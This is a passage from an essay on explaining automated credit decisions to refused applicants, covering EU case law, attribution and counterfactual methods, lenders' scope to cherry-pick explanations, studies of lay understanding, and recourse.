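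A card for the refused loan applicant could show that an income of 46 or more is enough, provided that her debt doesn't rise above 12 and she stays at her address. If she moves, she will need 48. She would benefit from knowing this because one obvious way to earn more is to take a better job in another city. With an income of 46 and no years at her new address, she would score 48 and be refused again. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem for people who change jobs to raise their income without knowing that the lender also counts length of employment.

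Cards for SHAP are harder to write. Günther and colleagues designed one for doctors who use a model to predict heart disease. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age were higher in older patients, so a doctor would assume that being older raises the predicted risk. But when they raised one patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell. The contributions of other inputs had changed along with age, and a chart of the age values alone could not show this. The card adds a band showing how far the prediction can move, and a very wide band means that doctors should not draw that kind of conclusion from the chart. Günther and colleagues accept that this card is more technical than the loan card, and hope that someone will develop a simpler version.

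Günther and colleagues also suggest that developers could supply such cards under the AI Act, so that a bank or employer can draw on them when an affected person asks for an explanation under Article 86. The bank would still have to decide which counterfactual to put on the card, and an applicant would learn the limits of that one route but nothing about the others. Some cards will only show that the advice is fragile, which is accurate but doesn't help an applicant get a loan. All of them make the letter longer, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect fewer people to read it as a result. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether the cards reduce misunderstandings to future studies.

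## When the information is withheld, incomplete or wrong

An explanation card can be no more accurate than the information the bank or credit agency puts in it. CK, the applicant who was refused a €10 phone contract, received information from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) that contradicted the refusal it was supposed to explain.

### CK's two scores

The score that D&B disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B had told her something untrue.

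CK could see that something was wrong only because the contradiction was blatant. If D&B had sent her a low score with a plausible but false explanation, she would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Even with the contradiction, she couldn't tell how D&B had arrived at the assessment that lost her the contract.

With the data and formula on the court-appointed expert's list, she could have redone the arithmetic. But many formulas give the same result for one person. The invented loan formula gives the refused applicant 34 points, and so does "income plus 4", which a dishonest lender could present as its rule. The applicant could not tell from her own record which rule the lender had used. The average applicant's record would show that "income plus 4" is false, because that applicant has an income of 40 and scored 58, not 44. This is why the expert also wanted a year of scores that D&B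 had calculated by the same rule.

The Vienna court asked whether people must receive enough information to check that the decision was really based on what the company told them. It feared that otherwise the right to information would be worthless, since any company could send incorrect information. The Court of Justice answered that CK could demand the credit profile made for the phone company, if D&B had withheld it, and that D&B would have to explain why the two results differed. It did not give her a right to the means of checking that explanation.

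*A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) concludes that people have "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". That goes slightly too far, since a false explanation would break the law. However, CK has no way to prove that an explanation is false.

A company can also claim that it has nothing to explain because it makes no automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that made this claim. The court disagreed, but a person who believed the agency would probably never have gone to court.

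### Trade secrets and other people's data

D&B had invoked trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an answer contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The result should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

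There are good reasons to protect some of this material. The expert's year of scores would include other people's credit ratings, and deleting their names might not be enough, since a date of birth and an address can identify someone. Lenders also worry that their models will be copied. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how an attacker can submit many queries to a model, collect the answers and train a copy that is almost as accurate. Metikoš (2025) reports in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* that the bank bunq persuaded a Dutch court that an explanation could help people evade its fraud detection.

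Companies claim trade secrets much more often than courts accept those claims, and Uber, Ola and Twitter all failed with such arguments. The Advocate General, who advised the Court of Justice on CK's case, thought that a plain description of how a system works would very rarely infringe anyone's rights. Metikoš therefore worries that the new procedure mainly gives companies a way to delay, since they can send the material to authorities that are already overloaded. Perhaps only the most patient applicants will ever get an answer. In another commentary, *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš (2025) calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest decisions.

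If the authority accepts that the material is secret, CK may never see it. She would then depend on the authority to compare it with what D&B had told her. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority must make that comparison, but the Court of Justice spoke only of weighing interests.

In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets courts limit access to documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and both sides' lawyers. A similar arrangement would let CK's lawyer test D&B's account without D&B having to publish the formula.

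The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to keep simple explanations ready so that they don't have to disclose technical details to anyone. This is sensible advice for its clients. CK would find a simple explanation easier to read, but it would give her less to check.

### Many defensible explanations

A bank can correctly follow a recognised method for explaining its decisions and still mislead people. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) gave the first full statement of this problem in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish between situations where everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug a model, and those where interests conflict. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to accuse it of discrimination, so it has an incentive to choose, from the many explanations available,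 one that is hard to contest.

Attribution methods can disagree about the same model and the same person. In one study that compared four methods, SHAP gave the first of 12 inputs a large share of the result, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input as most important. The same study found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in German credit data with 20 inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a larger comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once, so better methods will not end the disagreement.

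A bank can also influence the explanation through its choice of comparison group. In an artificial example, Bordt and colleagues moved almost the entire attribution from one input to another by changing the group. A bank could hide discrimination this way. Suppose its model takes points off for being a woman, and the bank compares a refused woman only with other women. Sex contributes nothing to the difference between them, so a correct calculation would give it zero points.

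Sudjianto and Burakov point out that grouping the inputs differently also changes the result. Suppose an applicant loses 6 points because three inputs are bad at the same time. The Shapley method assigns 2 points to each. If the lender first merges two of them into a single factor called "credit history", that factor gets 3 points, not 4, and might drop off a short list of reasons.

A bank could choose its model partly for the explanations it gives. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model that agreed on 94% of their predictions for a diabetes dataset but gave different explanations for a case on which they agreed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and traced much of the disagreement between explanations to the type of model. A plausible explanation is also weak evidence that a model works. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP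 explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same model trained on random labels.

A model can also be deliberately designed to produce misleading explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, cite research on models that discriminate against real people while their LIME and SHAP explanations look unbiased. This works because both methods feed the model artificial variations of a person's record, many of which resemble no real applicant. The model can treat those variations without bias and still discriminate in its real decisions.

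There is no single agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established tests can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

A lender with no bad intentions can leave out what an applicant most needs to know. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 and recent loan inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. If the credit-use figure is wrong, correcting it would take 4 off the score, more than fixing either listed factor, but the applicant would have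 no reason to check it based on the notice.

### Choosing the yardstick afterwards

Hinns and colleagues study the same problem in counterfactual explanations. In their opening example, a lender tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two years longer. She gets a raise, waits two years and is approved. The lender had also found that she would have got the loan if she had been a man, but did not tell her. It had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own rule it should have given her that one.

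Under one definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the best one under the provider's actual procedure. A provider can hide this by looking at the candidate explanations first and then choosing the criterion for the best one. In one example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applied for a loan, and there were five changes that would have got it for her.

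| Change | Inputs changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | **2** | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | **1.025** |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |

A lender that counts changes has to send the first, which reveals that her sex mattered, but one that measures distance can send the second. Both measures are standard, so an outsider would have little reason to object to either.

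They then tested how easily an auditor could catch such a lender. In a run on real income data, the provider claimed only to minimise the number of changes, but secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had all the stated code and could check many cases, whereas Alice would have had one case and no code. The auditor found nothing wrong after checking ten cases, but checking 100 exposed eight that contradicted the provider's claim.

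A short explanation is also not a sign of honesty. The software searches partly at random, and in 25 of 100 paired comparisons the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average than the unrestricted search.

### Checks by applicants themselves

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that, for many common explanation methods, rejected applicants cannot check their explanations by pooling their letters and looking for contradictions when the model has many inputs. LIME, for instance, explains a decision with a simple rule that the model is supposed to follow for people similar to the applicant. Testing the rule requires the results of several such people, and there may be none. For example, if a model has 20 independent inputs and half of all applicants resemble her on any one of them, only about one in a million resembles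 her on all 20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of affected people cannot verify explanations in such cases, even with an NGO coordinating them. An auditor would need more access to the model.

A cryptographic check would let an applicant verify how her explanation was produced without having to find similar people. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the lender to one model without revealing it. Each explanation comes with a mathematical proof that the lender computed it from the committed model by the stated method. In tests on small models with a standard version of the explanation method LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half. Checking one took about a tenth of a second, so an applicant with the right software could check a proof herself.

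Such a system would stop a company from making decisions with one model and explaining a different one. It would not show that the method was a good choice or that the applicant's data were correct. A model built to produce harmless-looking explanations under LIME would also still pass.

### A method fixed by a court

A German regional court has decided how one credit agency must explain its scores, rather than letting the agency choose the method. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerns a woman whom several banks had refused loans of about €3,000. The court ordered the agency to tell her which scores it had sent the banks, which of her data it had used, and what each score would have been without each item. It rejected the agency's trade-secret defence and awarded her €3,000 in damages. It is a first-instance judgment, so other courts need not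 follow it.

Leaving out one item at a time is known to miss some items that affect the result. If either of two late payments is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to have caused it. The court anticipated this and told the agency to remove similar items together. That would not help if a late payment and a recent move could each trigger the same penalty on its own, because they are different kinds of data.

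Still, the agency can no longer pick whichever method looks best. Hinns and colleagues want regulators to set such rules for whole sectors, covering the types of model, the method, the measure of distance and the handling of random choices. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026) similarly looks to technical standards to define what counts as "meaningful" information. The woman in Bayreuth cannot recalculate the scores she receives, so somebody with access to the model would have to do it for her.

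### Records and inspections

That person would need the model as it was on the day of the decision. CK's case reached the Court of Justice years after her refusal, and a company may replace its model several times in that time. The decision can be checked later only if the company has kept the applicant's data, the version of the model and the settings of the explanation software. The expert who requested a year of scores assumed that D&B had kept them. A company could alter its records before an inspection, but a commitment like the one in *ExpProof* would make a swapped model detectable.

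Data protection authorities can already demand all the information they need from a company, and their staff have a duty of secrecy, so trade secrecy should not be a reason to withhold it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. If a lender had refused Alice a loan, the examiner could change only the sex on her application and run the model again. If the refusal became an approval, the test would show that sex had affected the decision, whatever explanation the lender had given Alice.

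That is a strong argument for using inspections to find discrimination. Inspections are less useful to a person who wants to know whether her own letter is true, because an understaffed authority would have to take up her case. Checking a random sample of letters would take less work and might make companies more careful with the rest.

### Models simple enough to disclose

Metikoš and others would rather require simple models for high-stakes decisions. If the lender published the invented loan formula, an applicant could check her own score with a calculator. Even if it didn't, four applicants with different enough records could use their exact scores to work out the formula's four unknown numbers (the starting value and three weights), and a fifth could test the result.

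Lenders object to giving detailed explanations because a competitor could submit a handful of made-up applications and use the explanations to work out the lender's rule. As a compromise, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* proposes a method for rule-based models that gives applicants true explanations without revealing the exact boundary between approval and refusal. This would protect the lender, but applicants would lose much of their ability to check the rule.

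Bordt and colleagues expect explanations of simple models to be harder to manipulate, though they call for more research on this. Some lies about simple models would also be easier to spot. Hinns and colleagues point out that a plain weighted sum cannot make a higher income help women and hurt men, so letters implying that pattern would contradict a bank's claim to use one. Retail banks have long used simple scorecards, but mostly by custom. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would stop a bank from replacing its scorecard with a model that no applicant could check.

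## Whether people understand the explanations they are given

Even a truthful explanation of a simple model is useful only to someone who understands it. Suppose the lender in the invented loan example sends the refused applicant her attribution, which shows that she lost 10 points on income, 8 on time at her address and 6 on debt compared with an average applicant. To find out whether she understood it, researchers could test at least four things.

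| Measure | A typical question | What success would mean for her |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | How well do you understand this system? | She is satisfied with the letter |
| Predicting the model | What score would this person get? | She can tell that an income of 40 would bring another refusal |
| Judging the decision | Is the system right in this case? | She notices that the lender has her debt wrong |
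| Knowing what to do next | What could this person change to get 50 points? | She finds a combination of income and debt that would be enough |

Many studies measure only one or two of these and call the result "understanding". That makes their findings hard to compare, because people can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Feeling informed

Earlier work showed that people's ratings of their own understanding can be misleading. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 107 online workers to imagine they were private lenders. The workers first saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the default risk, and rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 on average. The researchers then added SHAP attributions by shading each borrower's details red or blue, depending on whether they raised or lowered the estimated risk.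 The average rating rose to 4.75.

Participants then answered eight questions about what the model would predict for other borrowers. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their ratings fell to 3.64, lower than before they had received any explanation.

Another 40 people took part in a similar study while a moderator watched over a video call. They spent almost 10 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with under 4 minutes for the online workers, but still got only 2.85 questions right on average. More careful reading apparently did not help much. The test was also hard because participants had to work out how the model treats borrowers in general from explanations of particular ones, whereas a refused applicant mostly needs to understand her own case. But if she wrongly believes she understands it, she has little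 reason to ask for help.

In nine experiments with 6,698 participants, Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying even though it makes it harder to understand (*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*). They tested scientific explanations, not refusal letters, and people who have just been refused something may be harder to satisfy. Still, a bank that chose its refusal letters by how satisfied customers were with them could end up with the ones that are harder to understand.

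### Predicting what the model will do

Two earlier experiments on interactive explanations seem to contradict each other. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 199 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants had to understand an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong accept to strong reject. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered, while the others each used one of four displays. Everyone then answered 12 questions about what the algorithm would do.

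| Display | Average correct answers out of 12 |
|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 |
| Fixed profiles, calculation hidden | 5.2 |
| Fixed profiles, calculation shown | 6.0 |
| Adjustable profiles, calculation hidden | 6.9 |
| Adjustable profiles, calculation shown | 7.5 |

People who could adjust an applicant's details and watch the decision change got about two more answers right than people shown fixed profiles, but took nearly five minutes longer. Seeing the calculation added about one correct answer, but it did not make people feel they understood the algorithm better. Even with the best display, people got more than a third of the questions wrong.

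*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) reports less success with interaction. In a supervised laboratory study, 80 people were shown a car insurance price with SHAP attributions. Some could re-sort the attributions and look up what the price would have been with, for example, a different car. These features made people more satisfied but did not significantly improve their tested understanding. Other participants got background information, such as an actuary's note on why each factor matters and a statement that gender did not affect the price. This also made people more satisfied, and the improvement in their understanding was close to statistically significant. Offering both together brought no additional benefit.

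Differences between the experiments could explain much of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues tested people on predicting decisions, which those with adjustable profiles had just practised. Bove and colleagues tested whether people could tell how a factor had influenced one particular price and whether the explanation applied to anyone else, and trying out other cars is poor practice for that. The admissions algorithm was a weighted sum, so what people learned from one profile largely applied to the next. The insurance model, as Bove and colleagues describe it, instead multiplied the expected cost of a claim by the expected number of claims, so a car's effect on the price in euros depended on the driver. The insurance study also had only about 20 people per version, too few to detect a modest improvement reliably.

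A bank that adds an adjustable calculator to its refusal letters can therefore expect it to help some applicants work out which changes would matter, but they may still not understand why the bank refused them.

Attributions on their own have a weaker record. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell tested them in 2023 with a simplified online adviser for life insurance in France, where the law requires an adviser to explain how a recommendation fits the client. Attributions did not improve people's understanding or help them decide when to follow the advice, compared with no explanation.

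*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) found that people had significantly more trouble with SHAP explanations of cases near a model's decision boundary, where a small change would reverse the result. An applicant who has only just missed the pass mark is in this position, and she may have the most to gain from understanding her letter. In the same study, counterfactuals and examples that the model had got wrong both improved understanding, though a bank is unlikely to show applicants its model's mistakes. In a doctoral thesis, Bove (2023) tested counterfactuals in a financial scenario and found that people who saw several at once understood more and were more satisfied. That supports telling the loan applicant about more than one way to reach 50 points.

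### Ranges instead of single values

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compare two types of counterfactual in a newer experiment, reported in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. A single-point counterfactual might be that a model's price estimate for a house would be €50,000 lower if the living area were 90 square metres. An interval counterfactual would give a range for the area, such as 85 to 95 square metres. The experiment had 236 Mechanical Turk workers in four groups, all of whom saw a model's estimates of Dutch house prices. One group also saw an attribution, one a single-point counterfactual and one an interval counterfactual, while the fourth saw no explanation.

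In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the model's estimate and guessed the true price. Their errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller with interval counterfactuals than with no explanation, a small but statistically significant improvement. The improvements with single-point counterfactuals (0.12) and attributions (0.10) were not significant. However, the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, and 0.16 is not much more than 0.12, so Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these firmly establish the superiority of intervals.

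This task also may not measure understanding. Participants already had the model's estimate, which was usually better than their own, so they could reduce their errors by staying closer to it without understanding it. In the next 20 rounds they had to predict the model's estimate, and no explanation made a significant difference.

In the last part, participants chose whether to estimate each price themselves or leave it to the model. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations did, but only when no details of the house were hidden. Röber and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust. They acknowledge that they would have had to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was justified.

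Trust may be a sensible goal for a tool that helps people price houses, but a refused applicant needs to know when the system is wrong. An explanation that persuaded Mary Louis to trust her screening score would not have helped her.

In an older experiment, Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had 100 people write about their own experiences while a program rated how positive the text was. Participants could therefore judge the ratings against something they knew. One version showed only an overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. People expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, but changed their minds after using both. Their comments suggest that the colours were distracting and undermined the simple theories they had formed about the program. Springer and Whittaker conclude that it may help to begin with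 simplified feedback that hides possible errors. That might make an app more pleasant to use, but an applicant who has to find the error in her file needs feedback that makes possible errors visible.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that do not follow. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four types of explanation for models that predicted disease. For each type, they asked one question the explanation could answer and one it could not, and always offered "cannot infer" as an answer.

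A chart of how the prediction changes with two inputs was the easiest to read, with 85% answering the first question correctly, compared with 53% for a counterfactual. Only 39% recognised what they could not conclude from the counterfactual, but people were significantly worse at recognising the limits of the chart. They also did worse with a list of how important each input was to the model overall, which many took as a guide to one patient's result. Among people shown that list, those who drew this unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that the list did not support it.

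Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. The participants considered an imaginary applicant, Alex, who had a score of 31 and wanted a higher credit limit. The interviewers showed them three explanations, one at a time: an attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input changed and the others didn't. For each explanation, they asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

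The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer they needed, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption about how it worked. Four of the nine used the attribution to work out what would happen if an input increased. One of them reasoned that three inputs had counted against Alex, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". If the loan applicant read "debt −6" that way, she would borrow more. Most people know that more debt wouldn't help, but they may not know whether to open or close an account.

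Seven participants assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual had mattered most. If the loan applicant learned that an income of 46 would have been enough, she might also conclude that income was the main reason for her refusal. But compared with people who narrowly passed, she had lost more points on her time at the address than on her income, so she could contest the wrong factor.

The interviewers then put all three explanations, which together contained every answer, on one screen. This did not reliably correct the mistakes. People tended to choose a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed, or ignore them if they seemed to conflict with it. A lender who prints several formats on one page would give applicants more complete information, but applicants may not work out for themselves which format answers which question.

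### Correcting the mistakes in conversation

The nine participants could also ask a chatbot questions. It replied with a suitable explanation but did not tell them why the one they had been looking at could not answer their question, and their mistakes often persisted. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi therefore built another chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If it cannot, the chatbot says why and offers one that can. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, while separate software calculates the figures from the credit model.

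They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group had a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third had the full version, which also supplied the missing explanation. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered questions about two new applicants without a chatbot.

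| Help before the test | Attribution: correct when it held the answer | Attribution: recognised that it did not | Curves: recognised that they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 68% | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79% | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also supplies the missing explanation | 80% | 66% | 61% |

These are large improvements. Answering "cannot tell" more often is unlikely to explain the gains in the last two columns, because it should have lowered scores on the questions that the explanation could answer, and those scores rose too. Extra time may account for some of the difference, since the groups with a chatbot took about six minutes longer to complete the study. The two chatbot groups took almost the same time, so the advantage of supplying the missing explanation is more certain. Even then, people missed more than a third of the limits minutes after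 discussing them. The online test also did not include counterfactuals, the format closest to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK.

The explanation on the screen did not contain the answers to more than three-quarters of the questions people asked, according to a rough classification by a language model. People who get a printed letter and have such questions can only guess or write to the company.

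Chatbots can also create false confidence. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on an experiment with 102 university students, found that a chatbot's explanations increased students' tendency to overestimate their own understanding. In the French insurance study, a more conversational style of explanation increased people's trust in the recommendations, sometimes to their detriment. A lender's chatbot might therefore reassure refused applicants without helping them. The chatbot in the credit-limit study worked because its designers had written down what each explanation cannot show and had it tell people about those limits. A company hoping to avoid complaints has little incentive to do the same.

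### Explanations that people never open

An explanation may affect people even if they never read it. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2025) reports experiments in which consumers felt that they understood an algorithm just because they believed an explanation was available. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. People who think they could look something up feel more in control, and they mistake this feeling for knowledge. This false sense of understanding could then lead them to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good reason. The strength of the effect depended partly on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

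This matters for laws that provide explanations on request, including Article 15 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act and California's new rules. Under such laws, a company can write "you have the right to an explanation" at the bottom of a refusal and send the explanation only to the few who ask. If the effect carries over, that sentence could make some people feel informed enough not to ask, and the company would look transparent even though few people learned why they were refused.

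It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to refused applicants. Ostinelli and colleagues studied people deciding whether to rely on an algorithm's recommendation, while a refused applicant has a strong reason to doubt the result. She may also not ask simply because, like many of the Dutch residents who did not complain, she does not know how.

American credit law lets lenders either give the reasons in the refusal notice or only offer them on request, which would allow a direct test. A lender could randomly assign refused applicants to one notice or the other, then ask both groups how well they understood the decision and what the reasons were. Until someone does this, it would be safer for laws to require the main reasons in the refusal itself and let people request the details. The layered explanations in the Dutch draft guidance come close to this arrangement.

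### From paid participants to people who were refused

Almost everything known about how people understand these explanations comes from participants who were unusually well educated and had lost nothing from the decisions being explained. Nearly all of Röber and colleagues' participants had a degree and all were fluent in English, while Chromik and colleagues' online study accepted only graduates. In the study of disease predictions, 64% had at least a bachelor's degree. The test of the credit-limit chatbot was open only to people using a desktop computer who had a good record of completing online tasks. People who struggle to read or know little of the study's language are unlikely to sign up for such studies, and some of the entry requirements would have excluded them.

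Even within these samples, more educated participants scored higher. In the admissions experiment, people with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly out of 12 than those without. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that their displays worked better for more educated people, but with about 40 people per display, they could easily have missed a difference. In the study of disease predictions, each step up in education, such as from high school to college, was associated with a score about a third of a point higher out of eight.

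The experimental conditions also made the explanations easier to understand. Participants could practise on many cases, often with feedback, and took the test minutes later. Some could earn a bonus for correct answers. A refused applicant usually gets one letter about one case and may have little time to read it.

She does have some advantages over the participants. The decision matters to her, so she is likely to read the letter more than once. She also knows her own circumstances, so if the letter gives her debt as €12,000 and she owes €2,000, she can spot the mistake without understanding the model. Someone reading about the imaginary Alex cannot tell whether his file is correct. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how well people can find errors in their own data.

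Motivation is less likely to prevent unsupported conclusions, because the people who drew them did not realise that anything was missing. An applicant who is desperate for a loan may be quicker to treat an attribution as a list of things to change. Stress could make this worse, though none of these experiments tested people who had just been refused in real life.

The failures in these studies are therefore more likely than the successes to recur among affected people. If graduates in a study cannot tell what an attribution leaves out, people with less schooling who receive the same attribution in a letter will probably not do better. A chatbot that helped the graduates might still be useless to someone who finds it hard to type a question in English. For someone who cannot read the letter at all, it may matter more whether the relative or adviser they show it to can understand it.

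## Using an explanation to get a different decision next time

An applicant who understands her refusal letter may seek recourse by changing her circumstances and applying again. Recourse takes the refusal as correct, whereas a person who contests a decision believes it is wrong, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) put it in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*

### The cheapest feasible change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned recourse into an optimisation problem:

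minimise cost(a; x), such that f(x + a) = approval and a is in A(x)

Here x is the applicant's record, f is the model with its pass mark, and a is an action, meaning a set of changes to the record. A(x) contains the actions open to someone with that record. The search resembles the one for a counterfactual explanation, but it excludes impossible changes and estimates the effort each action would take. If nothing in A(x) leads to approval, the applicant has no recourse. When the model is a plain weighted sum, the software can prove that no such action exists.

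What belongs in A(x) depends on the input. The refused loan applicant can try to raise her income and reduce her debt. Her years at her address go up by one each year without any effort, and drop to zero if she moves. Some inputs, such as the highest degree a person has earned, can change in only one direction. Others, such as place of birth, never change.

Small design choices can decide whether people have recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. The models were about equally accurate, but only some gave every refused customer a way to qualify. In the others, the obstacle was an input recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that a person's default would eventually stop counting against them.

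An applicant can also have recourse in the formal sense but gain little from it. In German credit data, one refused applicant had asked to borrow $7,432 over 36 months. One way to get approved was to own a telephone and borrow $912 over seven months.

### From a counterfactual to a plan

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on recourse, gives the example of a student who has failed a multiple-choice exam. She could learn that she would have passed if she had answered A to question 3 and B to question 6. That counterfactual is correct but of little use for next week's retake, which will have different questions.

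A less obvious problem with counterfactuals for loans is that changing one input usually changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this example save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. The raise then adds $10,000 to the total and the savings add $15,000, which is exactly enough. Someone following the salary counterfactual would look for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

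Side effects can also make an action fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice farmers who learn that a higher field would give a better harvest. A higher field is also colder, which may cancel the gain. The researchers prove that changing just the inputs listed in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the record it describes only if those inputs do not affect any others.

A borrower's best option also depends on how long each change would take. Barocas and colleagues consider a borrower who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait.

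To give better advice, a lender needs a causal model, an account of which inputs affect which others and by how much. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell deliberately left this out of *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They thought that building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be extremely hard, and that counterfactuals were useful without one, for instance for finding errors in the data. The salary example supports their caution, because it shows that causal advice based on an average can mislead people whose habits are not average. If the applicant saves only 10% of a raise, a salary of $85,000 brings the total to just $215,000, and the lender will refuse the application again.

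### A pass mark that moves

The loan applicant had a score of 34 and needed 50. One way for her to reach 50 was to have an income of 37 and a debt of 6 (in thousands of euros), and she could achieve both by taking a better-paid job. Suppose she moves house for such a job, earns €7,000 more over the next year and, leaving tax aside, puts €6,000 of it towards her debt. Because she moved, she again has only one year at her address. Her score is now 20 + 37 − 9 + 2 = 50.

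She applies again, but the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 55 and refuses her.

Advice on how to get a different decision next time could easily become invalid. Lenders routinely retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change, according to Barocas and colleagues. Even retraining on the same data can invalidate earlier advice, because training involves chance variation, according to several studies cited in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025).

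Researchers have responded with "robust" recourse, which looks for actions that would still work if the model or the applicant's data turned out somewhat different. In the loan example, the lender could have told her to aim for 55 from the start. Every €1,000 she earns and puts towards her debt is worth 2.5 points, so the extra 5 points would have required another €2,000. She would have had to find that money to guard against a change that the lender controls. If the pass mark had stayed at 50, the extra effort would have been unnecessary, and if it had risen to 60, she would still have fallen short.

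A margin may also be too small for long delays. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated applicants who act on robust advice after a delay, while conditions keep changing. The stronger the trend, the more often the advice failed. Their proposed method, which forecasts the trend and builds it into the advice, did better in their simulations. However, it depends on a reasonably good forecast, and their analysis keeps the model itself fixed, so the method would not have accounted for the applicant's new pass mark.

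### Whether the lender should keep its word

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued, as Barocas and colleagues report, that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who makes the recommended changes would get the loan, even if the model has changed since.

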